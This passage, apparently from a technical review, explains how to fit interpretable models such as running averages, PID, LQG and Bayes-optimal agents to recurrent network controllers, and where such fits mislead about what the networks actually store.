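
In a grey-box fit, the analyst decides beforehand what the state variables and parameters mean, and uses the recording only to find the parameters' values.

### Fitting named parameters

The order-one controller of the cart, written with three unknowns, is

z(t+1) = λ z(t) + (1 − λ) o(t)

a(t) = −p o(t) − k [o(t) − z(t)]

where p is the pull towards zero, k the strength of the brake and λ the fraction of the running average that survives each step. The analyst guesses the three values, runs the equations on the observations that the network received, and compares the resulting actions with the network's own. A numerical search then changes the values until the sum of squared differences is as small as possible. If the network draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the same values also maximise the likelihood, which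 is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions. For a policy that chooses between discrete actions, the likelihood is the natural criterion from the start. Unlike subspace identification, the search can end in a poor local optimum, so it is sensible to repeat it from several starting guesses.

The assumed structure removes the freedom to choose coordinates. In a black-box model of order one with A = 0.9, doubling z changes B from 0.1 to 0.2 and C from 0.05 to 0.025 without changing any action. The grey-box model requires B = 1 − A = 0.1, which rules out the second version. Behaviour determines A, D and the product CB, and the parameters follow from these as λ = A, k = CB/(1 − A) and p = −D − k. With A = 0.9, CB = 0.005 and D = −0.06, this gives λ = 0.9, k = 0.05 and p = 0.01.

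However, the same formulas can describe any order-one model as a running average unless A is exactly 1, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network keeps one. With one observation and one action, behaviour determines 2n + 1 numbers for a linear model of order n. A structure with that many free parameters may only rename those numbers, but one with fewer can be tested by checking whether it fits a recording.

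After the fit, the analyst examines the residuals, the differences between the network's actions and the model's. If the network does not sample its actions randomly, every residual is a model error. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with any term whose coefficient the fit adjusts freely, so the analyst has to check for correlations with quantities the model leaves out. A correlation with older observations suggests a missing memory, and a correlation with squared observations suggests a missing nonlinearity. Testing a black-box model of the same order on the same fresh episodes helps measure how much the assumed structure reduces accuracy.

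The curvature of the log-likelihood around its peak, called the Fisher information, determines the uncertainty of each parameter. A sharp peak gives a narrow interval. If the likelihood is flat in some direction, the recording can't determine that combination of parameters, as with k when the cart stands still. The usual intervals assume that the model structure is right.

### PID control as a recurrent network

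Most industrial feedback loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The action is a weighted sum of the present error e (the target minus the measurement), the accumulated error I and the error's rate of change. With a sampling period Δ, the equations are

I(t) = I(t−1) + Δ e(t)

a(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i I(t) + K_d [e(t) − e(t−1)]/Δ

Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write this controller as a small linear recurrent network, a form that they describe as a classical result. Its memory contains two numbers, I(t−1) and e(t−1). Regrouping the terms gives

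a(t) = K_i I(t−1) − (K_d/Δ) e(t−1) + (K_p + ΔK_i + K_d/Δ) e(t)

In state-space form, with the error as input, A = [1, 0; 0, 0] and B = [Δ; 1]. These matrices are fixed, and all three gains sit in the readout. If c₁, c₂ and c₀ are the weights on the stored integral, the stored error and the present error, the gains are

K_i = c₁, K_d = −Δc₂, K_p = c₀ − Δc₁ + c₂

Each set of weights corresponds to exactly one set of gains. For Δ = 0.1, the weights 0.5, −3 and 5.05 give K_i = 0.5, K_d = 0.3 and K_p = 2. A general second-order model has five parameters that can be determined from behaviour. PID has only three, because it fixes the eigenvalues of A at 1 and 0, so a recording can be inconsistent with the PID assumption.

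The network's readout weights are harder to interpret than the PID gains. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues ran the network and a textbook PID in closed loop on eight simulated plants, including an inverted pendulum and two coupled tanks. The two controllers' actions and outputs agreed to about 13 decimal places. But the separate terms in the network's readout were about ten times as large as the proportional, integral and derivative terms, and largely cancelled each other. The researchers also trained each set of parameters on the cost of a single plant transition, with no existing controller to imitate. Gradient descent needed at most 156 iterations when it adjusted the gains and at least 35,668 when it adjusted the readout weights.

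A perfect PID fit still doesn't determine what a network stores. The same controller has an incremental form, which remembers its last action and the last two errors:

a(t) = a(t−1) + α₀ e(t) + α₁ e(t−1) + α₂ e(t−2)

With the right starting values, both forms produce the same actions for every sequence of errors, so only a test on the network's internal state could tell them apart. Suppose someone raises the stored previous error by 1 in the example with Δ = 0.1 and keeps the incoming errors as recorded. In the first form, the next action is 3 lower than it would have been and later actions don't change. In the incremental form, α₁ = −8 and α₂ = 3, so the next action is 8 lower and every later action is 5 lower.

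Building a PID into a network doesn't guarantee that the PID's gains describe the network either. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues added the output of an eight-unit tanh network to a heavily tuned PID and trained both together on three families of simulated plants. The cost fell by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9%, and the median changes in K_p and K_i were below 4%. These small changes in the gains don't reveal how much the tanh network contributed. The average magnitude of its output was 1.29, 1.00 and 0.34 times that of the applied action. The tanh network must have opposed the PID part or pushed beyond the actuator's limit, but the study didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

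### Why an LSTM cannot integrate for ever

A standard LSTM can't reproduce the integral's permanent memory over unlimited time. Every entry of its hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so a linear readout with weights W_j and bias b satisfies

|a(t)| ≤ Σ |W_j| + |b|

A constant error of 1 makes the integral term grow without limit, so any PID with a nonzero K_i eventually exceeds this bound on the LSTM's action, whatever the LSTM's width or weights. For example, 64 readout weights of magnitude 0.5 and no bias limit the action to 32. With K_i = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the integral term alone reaches 32 after 320 steps.

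The theorem doesn't cover readouts from the LSTM's cell state, which can grow beyond 1. Its argument also fails when the actuator clips large actions, because the PID's applied action is then bounded too. The theorem also allows good approximations over a limited time. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained LSTMs with 8 and 32 units to output the running integral of an error signal over sequences of 32 to 256 steps. The median normalised error was 0.02 to 0.07 for sequences of up to 128 steps, but 0.89 to 0.92 at 2,048.

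These networks weren't controllers, but the result matters for PID surrogates of LSTM policies. A surrogate fitted to short episodes could match the policy almost exactly on them, but its eigenvalue of 1 would still misrepresent the network's memory. The test episodes therefore have to include a control error that lasts at least as long as the surrogate is meant to run.

### The effect of a missing term

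An incomplete structure can also change the parameters that it does include. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues analyse a plant for which the best one-step action is

a = (1/2) e + (1/22) I + (6/11) d − (6/55) e²

where d is the change in the error since the last step. Suppose that this is the controller, and that an analyst fits a PID, which has no e² term. If e, I and d are independent with variance 1 and mean zero, the fitted K_p is 1/2. If the average error is 1/2 instead, part of e² looks like a multiple of e. The regression of e² on e has slope 1.3, so the fitted K_p becomes

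1/2 − (6/55) × 1.3 = 197/550 ≈ 0.36

The controller is the same in both recordings, but its proportional gain appears to have fallen by 28%, from 0.50 to 0.36. The fit percentage is about 75% both times, so you can't detect the problem from it. With 10,000 samples, the usual 95% intervals would be roughly 0.50 ± 0.004 and 0.36 ± 0.003. More data would narrow the intervals without bringing the two estimates closer together.

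Adding the e² term gives K_p = 1/2 for either recording. Refitting the model to differently chosen episodes is therefore a useful check, and a parameter that changes by much more than its interval indicates that the assumed structure is wrong. But an incomplete model can still give stable values if all the recordings cover the same conditions.

### An estimator and a feedback gain

A grey-box fit can also assume the structure of a linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, which combines a filter with a feedback gain. An analyst who has the simulator knows the plant's matrices Aₚ, Bₚ and Cₚ, so only the filter gain K and the feedback gain L need to be fitted. If the state is an estimate of position and velocity in known units, its coordinates seem to be fixed.

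For the cart they aren't. K and L each have two entries, and behaviour determines four numbers for a model of order two without a direct term. The structure has no parameters to spare, and its equations have more than one solution:

| | Filter gain K | Feedback gain L | Eigenvalues of the filter's error | Eigenvalues of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | [0.9; 0.2] | [0.06, 0.5] | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.7 |
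| Second solution | [0.5; 0.06] | [0.2, 0.9] | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 |

The two controllers give the same outputs for every input. For example, after a position reading of 1 followed by zeros, both output −0.154, then +0.050, then +0.078. Yet the first estimates quickly and corrects gently, while the second estimates slowly and corrects hard. With either controller, the cart and controller together have the eigenvalues 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These eigenvalues determine the controller's behaviour, but any two of them could belong to the filter. That leaves six possible divisions, each with a different K and L. To choose between them, the analyst needs either another assumption, such as a known noise level that determines the best K, or a recording of the hidden state.

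### State estimates and value gradients

As Leeftink and colleagues argue, the same memory can hold the co-state, the gradient of the future cost, instead of the state estimate. Their derivation uses continuous time. With Q and R as the costs of states and actions, and the other symbols adapted, the usual optimal controller is

dx̂/dt = (Aₚ − KCₚ) x̂ + Bₚ a + K o

a = −R⁻¹BₚᵀP x̂

The matrix P solves the Riccati equation

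AₚᵀP + PAₚ − PBₚR⁻¹BₚᵀP + Q = 0

and the lowest possible future cost from state x, ignoring noise, is ½xᵀPx. The co-state is therefore Px. Now define the hidden state as h = Px̂. If P is invertible, substituting x̂ = P⁻¹h gives

dh/dt = P(Aₚ − KCₚ − BₚR⁻¹BₚᵀP)P⁻¹ h + PK o

a = −R⁻¹Bₚᵀ h

Suppose a plant has one state variable, with dx/dt = a, Q = 4, R = 1 and K = 3. The Riccati equation becomes −P² + 4 = 0, so P = 2. The first form is dx̂/dt = −5x̂ + 3o with a = −2x̂, and the second is dh/dt = −5h + 6o with a = −h. For a constant observation of 1, x̂ settles at 0.6 and h at 1.2, and both forms give an action of −1.2. If h starts at twice x̂, the two forms give identical actions for every sequence of observations, so we can't use behaviour to choose between the two readings.

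The equivalence depends on P being invertible, which Leeftink and colleagues assume. P isn't invertible if the cost ignores part of the plant, such as the lamp beside the cart. The co-state then has no component for the lamp, so it can't be the whole memory of a controller that must track the lamp because of a shared sensor. A fitted model order above the rank of P would be behavioural evidence that the controller stores more than the gradient.

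For their test on trained networks, Leeftink and colleagues used the FitzHugh-Nagumo system, a nonlinear oscillator with two state variables. The policies had 64 hidden units, observed only one of the variables, and learned to bring the oscillator to rest. Separately, the researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories with their co-states, then fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the co-states and tested it on held-out trajectories.

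A good score alone wouldn't be evidence that the hidden state encodes the co-state, because a hidden state that tracks the plant's state also predicts the co-state fairly well. On the optimal trajectories, a linear map from the true state explained 87% of the co-state's variance. Leeftink and colleagues used this percentage as a ceiling for state tracking, recalculated it for the states that each policy visited, and reported how far the hidden state exceeded it. The table gives the percentage of variance explained, averaged over ten training runs, with the difference from the ceiling in brackets.

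| Network type | Trained on reward only | Trained to match the co-state as well |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| GRU | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| minGRU | 0.885 (+0.024) | 0.915 (+0.055) |
| minLSTM | 0.864 (+0.003) | 0.920 (+0.060) |
| LRU | 0.865 (+0.008) | 0.867 (+0.033) |
| S6 | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

The gates of the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM depend on the hidden state, while those of minGRU and minLSTM don't. The LRU (linear recurrent unit) and S6 have linear recurrences. The theory fits these last four types more closely than the GRU and LSTM, but of the four, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling after training on reward alone. With the additional objective, all except the LRU clearly exceeded it. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the type of recurrence.

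For ordinary policies, the evidence for the co-state reading is weak. Even S6's result has another possible explanation. The ceiling applies to a memory that contains the plant's state in linear form, but a hidden state with 64 entries can also contain nonlinear functions of that state, which a linear map could combine into the co-state even if the policy never used that combination. The additional objective raised the reward of LSTM, GRU and S6 policies on two simulated humanoid robots. But on the oscillator it also improved the estimate of the plant's state in every policy type except the LRU, so better estimation might explain part of the benefit.

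### Rational agents with a mistaken model

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian structure assumes that the controller has a correct model of the plant. Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, drops this assumption. It treats an agent as acting optimally under its own model of the task, which may be wrong, and infers that model from the agent's behaviour.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, tested the method on a simulated version of an animal experiment. A target called a firefly flashes briefly on a plain. The agent steers towards it by controlling its forward and turning speeds, and receives a reward if it stops close enough. The ground moving past gives the agent a noisy impression of its speed, but there are no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its position relative to the target.

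The unknown parameters θ describe the task as the agent understands it, including its noise and rewards, and may differ from the true parameters. Finding the best policy separately for every candidate θ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train a single policy network that receives θ as an additional input. Each training episode uses a new θ, and the network learns to act well across all these values. The result is an ensemble of approximately optimal agents, one for each internal model. Each agent's memory is a belief rather than a learned hidden state. The belief consists of an estimate of the situation and the uncertainty of that estimate, and an extended Kalman filter updates both at every step.

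To infer θ for a new agent, the method searches for the member of the ensemble whose actions match best. The experimenter knows the agent's positions and actions but not what it perceived. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. It draws 50 plausible sequences of observations under the current θ and computes the belief that each would produce. Then it adjusts θ to increase the average of

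Σ [ln O(o(t) | s(t); θ) + ln π(a(t) | b(t); θ)]

where s is the state of the world, b the belief, O the probability of an observation and π the probability of an action. With a neural network, the analyst can record the observations, so the sampling step is unnecessary and only the second term remains.

A simpler version of the task shows the effect of a mistaken model. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, let an agent move along a line without any observations. After each step, the agent adds g, the distance it thinks a step covers, to its believed position. If a step really covers 1 unit but g = 0.8, an agent heading for a target 8 units away takes ten steps and stops 2 units too far. The experimenter can infer g from such errors.

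In both papers, the inferred parameters closely matched the true ones. Daptardar and colleagues found nearly all the true values for the one-dimensional task within their 95% intervals, and the beliefs they reconstructed for the full task followed the agent's own. Kwon and colleagues used 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 steps each, and the likelihood peaked closer to the true values as the number of trajectories grew.

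### Agents outside the assumed family

In these tests, the simulated agents came from the same family of optimal agents as the candidate models. The results show that the algorithm can find the right member of the family if there is one, but not what it returns for any other agent. Daptardar and colleagues say that a good fit to real data doesn't imply that the agent belongs to the assumed class. They suggest widening the class where necessary, which makes the model harder to compute and interpret.

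In the walk along the line, a second agent could know the correct length of its steps but overestimate every distance by 25%. It would judge the target, 8 units away, to be 10 units away, take ten steps and stop 2 units too far. It would stop where the first agent does for every target distance. If the family contains only different values of g, the method would infer g = 0.8 with a narrow interval and good predictions, even though this agent's model of its own movement is correct.

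*Inverse Rational Control* (2018), the method's predecessor for discrete tasks, used an additional check. It inferred the parameters of an agent that searched two boxes for rewards, then simulated a new agent with the inferred values and found that it behaved consistently with the original. Applied to a trained network, this check would test closed-loop faithfulness and could reveal some wrong structures, but the agent that misjudges distances would pass.

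Assuming that the agent acts optimally can introduce error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which analyses the related problem of inferring only an agent's reward, proves that a model in which the agent always acts optimally isn't robust to any misspecification. A Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain, is robust to many kinds. The theorem doesn't directly cover methods that also infer the agent's beliefs, but trained networks rarely act exactly optimally, so the concern still applies.

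Kwon and colleagues mention related work by Chalk, Tkačik and Marre, who inferred the function that a recurrent neural network performs. For inverse rational control, a recurrent policy trained on the firefly task would be a harder test than an agent from the ensemble. An experimenter could train the policy in a simulator where each step covers 0.8 units, then record it in one where each step covers 1. The method should infer a gain near 0.8, even though the policy's memory is a learned hidden state rather than a Kalman filter. Training a second policy to misjudge distances would show whether the method can recognise an agent outside its family.

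## Controlled tests: networks whose correct model is known

Inferences about an ordinary controller's computation are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Some tasks are simple enough that researchers can derive it. For a linear task, they can use algebra to reduce the network's equations to a few variables. For a simple guessing or gambling task, they can use probability theory to work out what an ideal agent needs to remember, then compare the network's hidden state with that.

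An exact reduction describes a particular network, while an ideal solution describes the task. The two aren't interchangeable, because a trained network could behave ideally while storing its information differently from the ideal solution.

### From 102 variables to four

Ger and Barak trained networks of 100 tanh units to bring the cart to rest using only its position. Each episode lasted 50 steps and began with a random position and velocity between −2 and 2. The loss was the squared distance from the target state, averaged over the episode, so a cart that passed through zero at speed was still penalized.

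For the mathematical analysis, they replaced tanh with the identity function. Cart and network then form one linear system:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + rᵀh(t)

h(t+1) = W h(t) + m [p(t) + v(t)]

The bracket is the new position, which the network receives before it updates its hidden state. Stacking p, v and the 100 entries of h gives a vector with 102 entries, whose update matrix is

P = [1, 1, 0; 0, 1, rᵀ; m, m, W]

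Now suppose that W has rank one, so that W = s qᵀ for two vectors s and q. The product W h(t) is then always a multiple of s, and the observation always adds a multiple of m. If the memory starts empty, the hidden state never leaves the plane spanned by these two vectors:

h(t) = α(t) m + z(t) s

Substituting this into the three equations gives

α(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

z(t+1) = (qᵀs) z(t) + (qᵀm) α(t)

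v(t+1) = v(t) + (rᵀs) z(t) + (rᵀm) α(t)

Together with p, that makes four variables, and the weights matter only through four scalar products, which Ger and Barak call overlaps. Since α(t) is simply the current observation, the overlaps are also the entries of a linear state-space model:

A = qᵀs, B = qᵀm, C = rᵀs, D = rᵀm

The network is therefore an order-one controller, however many units it has. If its overlaps are 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.06, it is identical to the running-average controller from the introduction. Adding the vector s to its hidden state has exactly the same effect as adding 1 to z in the order-one model. In this case, we can prove algebraically that the surrogate is mechanistically faithful, rather than inferring it from a good fit.

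One eigenvalue of the four-variable system is zero, because α duplicates the position. The other three solve

(λ − 1)²(λ − A) − D(λ − A) − BC = 0

B and C appear only as a product. Doubling s and halving q leaves W unchanged but doubles C and halves B, so even the weights don't determine the unit of z.

The reduction depends on the rank of W. In the trained networks, one eigenvalue of W was far from zero and the rest were close to it. The recurrent weights were small at initialisation, which favours this outcome. A network with larger initial weights might keep additional memories, but a minimal realisation would omit any that didn't affect the action.

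### Three stages of learning

Ger and Barak used the reduced system to explain how the networks learn. The loss fell quickly, plateaued and then fell again.

In Stage 1, the network learns to push against the current position. W hardly changes, so the network is still the memoryless controller from the introduction, with D as its gain σ. No value of D brings the cart to rest, but a positive D makes its motion grow much faster than a negative D of the same size. With D = 0.01, the motion grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold over 50 steps. With D = −0.01, the swings grow by only 28% over the same 50 steps. Networks that started from different overlaps all ended this stage with a small negative D.

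Stage 2 is the plateau, during which the recurrent weights develop a memory that lets the network infer velocity. The stage ends when all the eigenvalues of P have magnitudes below 1. In the order-one controller, adding this memory lowers the largest eigenvalue magnitude from 1.030 (BC = 0) to 0.988 (BC = 0.005).

The plateau lasts because short-term and long-term control conflict. A more negative D corrects the position sooner but makes later swings larger. Ger and Barak combined a loss for the third time step with a loss for the distant future, and the combined loss reproduced the zigzag path of the dominant eigenvalue. They also tested this account by training networks from the same starting point on episodes of different lengths. As predicted, short episodes moved the eigenvalue away from stability and long ones moved it towards stability.

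In Stage 3, the cart's motion becomes fast and stops oscillating, and another slow eigenvalue emerges. Applying gradient descent directly to the four overlaps reproduced the full network's loss in this stage, both with and without a penalty for large forces. The correct surrogate changes during training, since a single gain is enough to describe the controller at the end of Stage 1 but the surrogate needs a state variable by the end of Stage 2.

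### An effective gain with two numbers

The exact reduction doesn't apply to the original tanh networks. For these, Ger and Barak recorded trajectories and fitted

a(t) ≈ −k₁ p(t) − k₂ v(t)

They call the pair (k₁, k₂) the effective gain. It places every network on a plane, where one can see whether a controller with those gains would be stable. Combining the rule with the cart gives the equation

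(λ − 1)² + k₂(λ − 1) + k₁ = 0

and both eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1 if 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2. The brake on velocity must therefore be stronger than the pull on position. During training, the networks crossed into the stable region just as the plateau ended.

The regression uses the true velocity, which the network never receives. The effective gain therefore describes what the network achieves in the loop, but not how it estimates velocity or how long its memory lasts.

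According to Ger and Barak, an exact mapping to two gains exists only if the network is linear and the motion of cart and network is effectively two-dimensional. Stage 2 meets the second condition best, because a complex pair of eigenvalues λ, λ̄ dominates and the remaining one is much smaller. The gains are then k₁ = |λ − 1|² and k₂ = 2(1 − Re λ). In Stage 3, an additional slow mode violates this condition, but the fitted gains were still a good approximation because this mode stayed strongly correlated with the others. If three or more slow modes vary independently, no pair of gains can describe the controller.

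The order-one controller is such a case. Its complex pair of eigenvalues gives k₁ = 0.059 and k₂ = 0.083, but the mode of its third eigenvalue, 0.983, decays just as slowly. When the cart moves along this third mode, z builds up to 1.2 times the position, and the memory term cancels almost all the direct term. At position 1, the controller's force is about 0.0003, while the two gains give −0.057. A regression on recorded trajectories would return compromise gains that depend on how the cart was started.

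### Imitating a controller on white noise

Ger and Barak also trained a student network by imitation. They fed white noise to a teacher network that had already learned the task, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student had the same architecture and initial weights as the network that learned by controlling the cart. Its training never involved controlling the cart, but they tested it on the cart as training went on.

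The student's control improved at first. Its loss on the cart then rose to a sharp peak, even though its imitation loss was falling, and control recovered only later. Over all of training, the imitation loss fell by a factor of about ten and the loss on the cart by a factor of about 10,000. Ger and Barak suggest that the student's output weights could grow too early because the imitation loss did not penalise long-term instability.

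A calculation with the order-one controller shows that a surrogate can match the controller's actions more closely than another and still control the cart worse. On white noise, the memory term accounts for only 3.5% of the variance of the actions, so a surrogate without memory, a = −0.06 o, has a fit of 81%. On the cart, this surrogate is unstable, and the swings double about every 24 steps. A second surrogate, which keeps the memory but halves every action, has a fit of only 50% but brings the cart to rest, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.982. Memory matters more on the cart because the cart's position changes slowly, so the running average follows it and the memory term becomes nearly as large as the direct term. White noise changes sign so often that the running average stays small.

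An analyst who chose between these surrogates by their fit on white noise would pick the one that fails. Subspace identification doesn't train a model gradually, so it has no direct counterpart to the student's peak. But truncating the model order creates the same problem, because a memory with little effect on the test recording may stabilise the loop.

*From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for learned controllers. Adding past measurements to the input of a directly trained policy reduced its error in predicting actions, but the policy failed every closed-loop trial with or without them. The controller with the smallest action error on recorded data also didn't have the smallest closed-loop error.

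Ger and Barak's second task strengthens the case for realistic inputs. A linear network moved a cursor to follow a target whose motion combined four frequencies between 0.1 and 0.4 Hz. Students trained to imitate the teacher on Gaussian white noise instead of the plant's state were unstable or ineffective. Students learned successfully only from recordings of the teacher controlling the cursor, and even then their closed-loop loss rose before it fell.

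White noise can still reveal a controller's internal dynamics if the imitation is accurate enough. Ger and Barak also trained linear students to imitate a linear teacher on white noise, repeating an analysis by Bordelon and colleagues. In each student, two eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix separated from the rest and converged to the values set by the teacher, while most of the others stayed close to their random starting values. The outputs thus determined the eigenvalues that affected behaviour, but not the rest of the matrix.

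### Comparing agents as state machines

Some tasks have a known ideal memory even though the network's equations don't simplify. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses such tasks to examine meta-trained agents, which practise on many versions of a task and must adapt to a new one within each episode.

In one task, the agent watches tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next toss. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability of heads after H heads and T tails is (H + 1)/(H + T + 2). After two heads and one tail, this is 0.6. The ideal agent, called Bayes-optimal, therefore needs to remember only the two counts, not the order of the tosses.

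Both this ideal agent and a recurrent network are state machines, with one rule for the next state and another for the output. Machine M simulates machine N if a function φ translates every state of N into a state of M such that

- whenever an input takes N from one state to another, the same input takes M between the translated states, and
- both machines give the same output for the same input in corresponding states.

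Mikulik and colleagues regard two machines as computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Simulation in only one direction is weaker. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different hidden states, while the ideal agent stores only the counts, "two heads, one tail". A function can map both hidden states to those counts, so the ideal agent simulates the network. No function can do the reverse, because it would have to map one pair of counts to two hidden states.

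Exact simulation is too strict a test for networks with continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely the networks approach it. They gave the trained network and the ideal agent the same inputs and recorded their states. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the network's state from 64 or 512 entries to the two to four dimensions of the ideal agent's memory. They trained a small feedforward network on 500 episodes to learn the translation φ and tested it on another 500.

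The state dissimilarity is the mean squared difference between translated and actual states. The output dissimilarity compares the outputs before and after translation. To obtain an output from a translated ideal state, the researchers inserted it into the recurrent network and set the remaining principal components to their averages.

The comparison covered ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. The prediction tasks used coin tosses, three-way categories, and numbers drawn from exponential or normal distributions. In the gambling tasks, called two-armed bandits, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payouts. All episodes lasted 20 steps. Each network had an LSTM layer between two fully connected layers.

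After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. Translation from network to ideal agent worked well, with low state dissimilarity in nearly all cases and low output dissimilarity. When translating from ideal agent to network, the output dissimilarity was not always negligible. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept more information than necessary, such as the order of the tosses, because training did not reward discarding it.

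Part of the difference may come from the method. The leading principal components accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' states. Setting the other components to their averages removes the remaining 3% to 12%, and the networks may use some of that variance to compute their output.

On the bandit tasks, untrained networks often had state dissimilarity no higher than that of trained networks, and the leading principal components accounted for 94% to 98% of the untrained networks' variance. A large random recurrent network tends to give every input history its own hidden state, so a flexible function can calculate the counts from that state even though the network has learned nothing. Finding an ideal agent's memory in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that memory, unless its outputs also match the agent's and an untrained network fails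 the same test.

### Near-optimal agents with different memories

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to two kinds of agent on a wider range of tasks. Both agents had a recurrent layer of 256 tanh units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer that fed the policy. In the baseline agent, RL², the whole network learned from reward alone. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the policy learned from reward.

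The tasks required different kinds of memory:

- In the two-armed bandit, the ideal agent counts the pulls and wins of each lever.
- In the Tiger task, the agent has to open the one of two doors that doesn't hide a tiger, and can pay to listen for noisy clues first. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with a probability of 10% per step.
- In the oracle bandit, one of ten levers pays more than the others, and an eleventh pays little but reveals which one it is.
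- In the latent goal cart, the agent sets the speed of a cart on a track. It must infer from noisy rewards whether its goal is at +1 or −1.

The table gives average state dissimilarities in hundredths. In each cell, the value before the slash is for translation from the network to the ideal agent, and the value after it is for the reverse.

| Task | RL², recurrent layer | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
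|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 1.19 / 11.43 | 5.41 / 5.38 | 1.77 / 0.81 |
| Dynamic Tiger (clues 80% accurate) | 0.01 / 29.5 | 0.04 / 6.27 | 0.10 / 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.51 / 53.72 | 6.45 / 51.29 | 0.08 / 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.64 / 36.02 | 2.35 / 30.51 | 0.24 / 13.16 |

Many network states may correspond to one ideal state, and the translation that minimises the squared error maps that ideal state to their average. The values after the slash are the remaining error, which measures how widely the network states scatter around this average. The ideal states could be calculated accurately from the RL² agent's recurrent layer in all four tasks, but that layer also varied in ways that the ideal agent's memory did not.

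The dynamic Tiger task shows most clearly that agents can behave alike but differ in memory. RL² and the predictive agent both earned close to the ideal reward. Their bottlenecks also had similar output dissimilarities, at 2.19 for RL² and 2.39 for the predictive agent in one direction, and 2.01 and 1.99 in the other. But the scatter in the bottleneck was about 3.5 times as large for RL². The rewards and choices alone would have given little reason to suspect this difference. In the oracle bandit, however, RL² also behaved worse. It learned to consult the informative lever but didn't use the answer consistently.

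The predictive agent's closer match holds for its bottleneck but not for its recurrent layer, which carries memory from step to step. The recurrent layer had reverse dissimilarities between 14.39 and 39.33 on the same four tasks, and on the two-armed bandit its value was nearly twice that of RL². Errors for different layers are measured in different spaces, so exact ratios between layers mean little. Even so, the recurrent layer seems to keep a detailed record of the past, which the bottleneck reduces to a compact summary. A surrogate whose state matches that summary would describe the information available to the policy but omit part of the memory that produces it.

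Kuo and colleagues also investigated why prediction helps. The bottleneck's size alone can't explain the result, because both agents had bottlenecks of the same size. The loss includes a term that limits how much the bottleneck's state changes between steps, and removing that term increased the dissimilarities in most tasks. Also training the recurrent layer on the reward brought no further improvement.

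A compact memory might help an agent in new conditions. In one test, agents trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accurate clues were given 80% accurate clues without retraining. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, and RL²'s was −25.6. However, RL² had also performed worse in the original condition, so its memory may not be the only reason for the gap.

### How far the small tasks generalise

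We can infer from good behaviour in these tasks the minimum that a network's memory must contain. A network that brings the cart to rest from its position alone must have some information about velocity, and one that predicts coin tosses ideally must have the counts or something that determines them. Behaviour doesn't show what else the network stores or in what form, and the simulation test also has limited power to determine the form. If the test allows a flexible translation, two memories are equivalent whenever each determines the other, so it couldn't distinguish a state estimate from the co-state of Leeftink and colleagues if each determined the other.

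The cart suits linear surrogates because the plant is linear and the tanh networks work mostly in their linear range. At the start of training, a typical input weight is about 0.1, so a position of 2 drives a unit to 0.2, where tanh differs from a straight line by just over 1%. Ger and Barak also calculated gradients directly, whereas reinforcement learning often has to estimate them from sparse rewards. Some of their findings about learning depend on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, reduced the zigzag and the plateau but did not eliminate them. The general pattern did carry over to the tracking task, in which the network learned frequencies one at a time, starting with the lowest.

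The simulation test doesn't require a linear network, but it needs a computable ideal solution. Mikulik and colleagues point out that the method could also compare two agents with no known optimum, though it would then be harder to generate input sequences that cover enough of the agents' possible experience. Twenty coin tosses can produce about a million sequences, but there are only 231 combinations of counts of heads and tails over all episode lengths up to 20. A robot's observations can't be summarized so briefly, and two agents that correspond on one set of recordings might not correspond on another. The two studies already use different recordings, since Mikulik and colleagues took trajectories from the trained network on the bandit tasks and Kuo and colleagues took them from the ideal agent.

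A larger task suggests that simple memory dynamics extend beyond toy problems. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) trained small networks to imitate a teacher that defends a goal in simulated air hockey. The teacher uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its surroundings. In the main comparison, the defender loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds during each shot. Some pairs of shots look identical at the moment the puck disappears but require different responses, so a policy without memory must fail on at least one shot in each pair.

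The students had 64 state variables. In one version, a diagonal matrix updated the variables linearly, so each acted as a separate memory with its own decay rate. Other versions added a nonlinear term of rank one, two or four. The purely linear student saved as many shots as the teacher and as a student with a GRU, and its recurrent part had 88% fewer parameters than the GRU's. The nonlinear terms did not measurably help. To guard against the drift that imitation alone can cause, Fan and Obst let preliminary students control the defender, recorded what the teacher would have done in the situations that arose, and trained the final students on the combined data.

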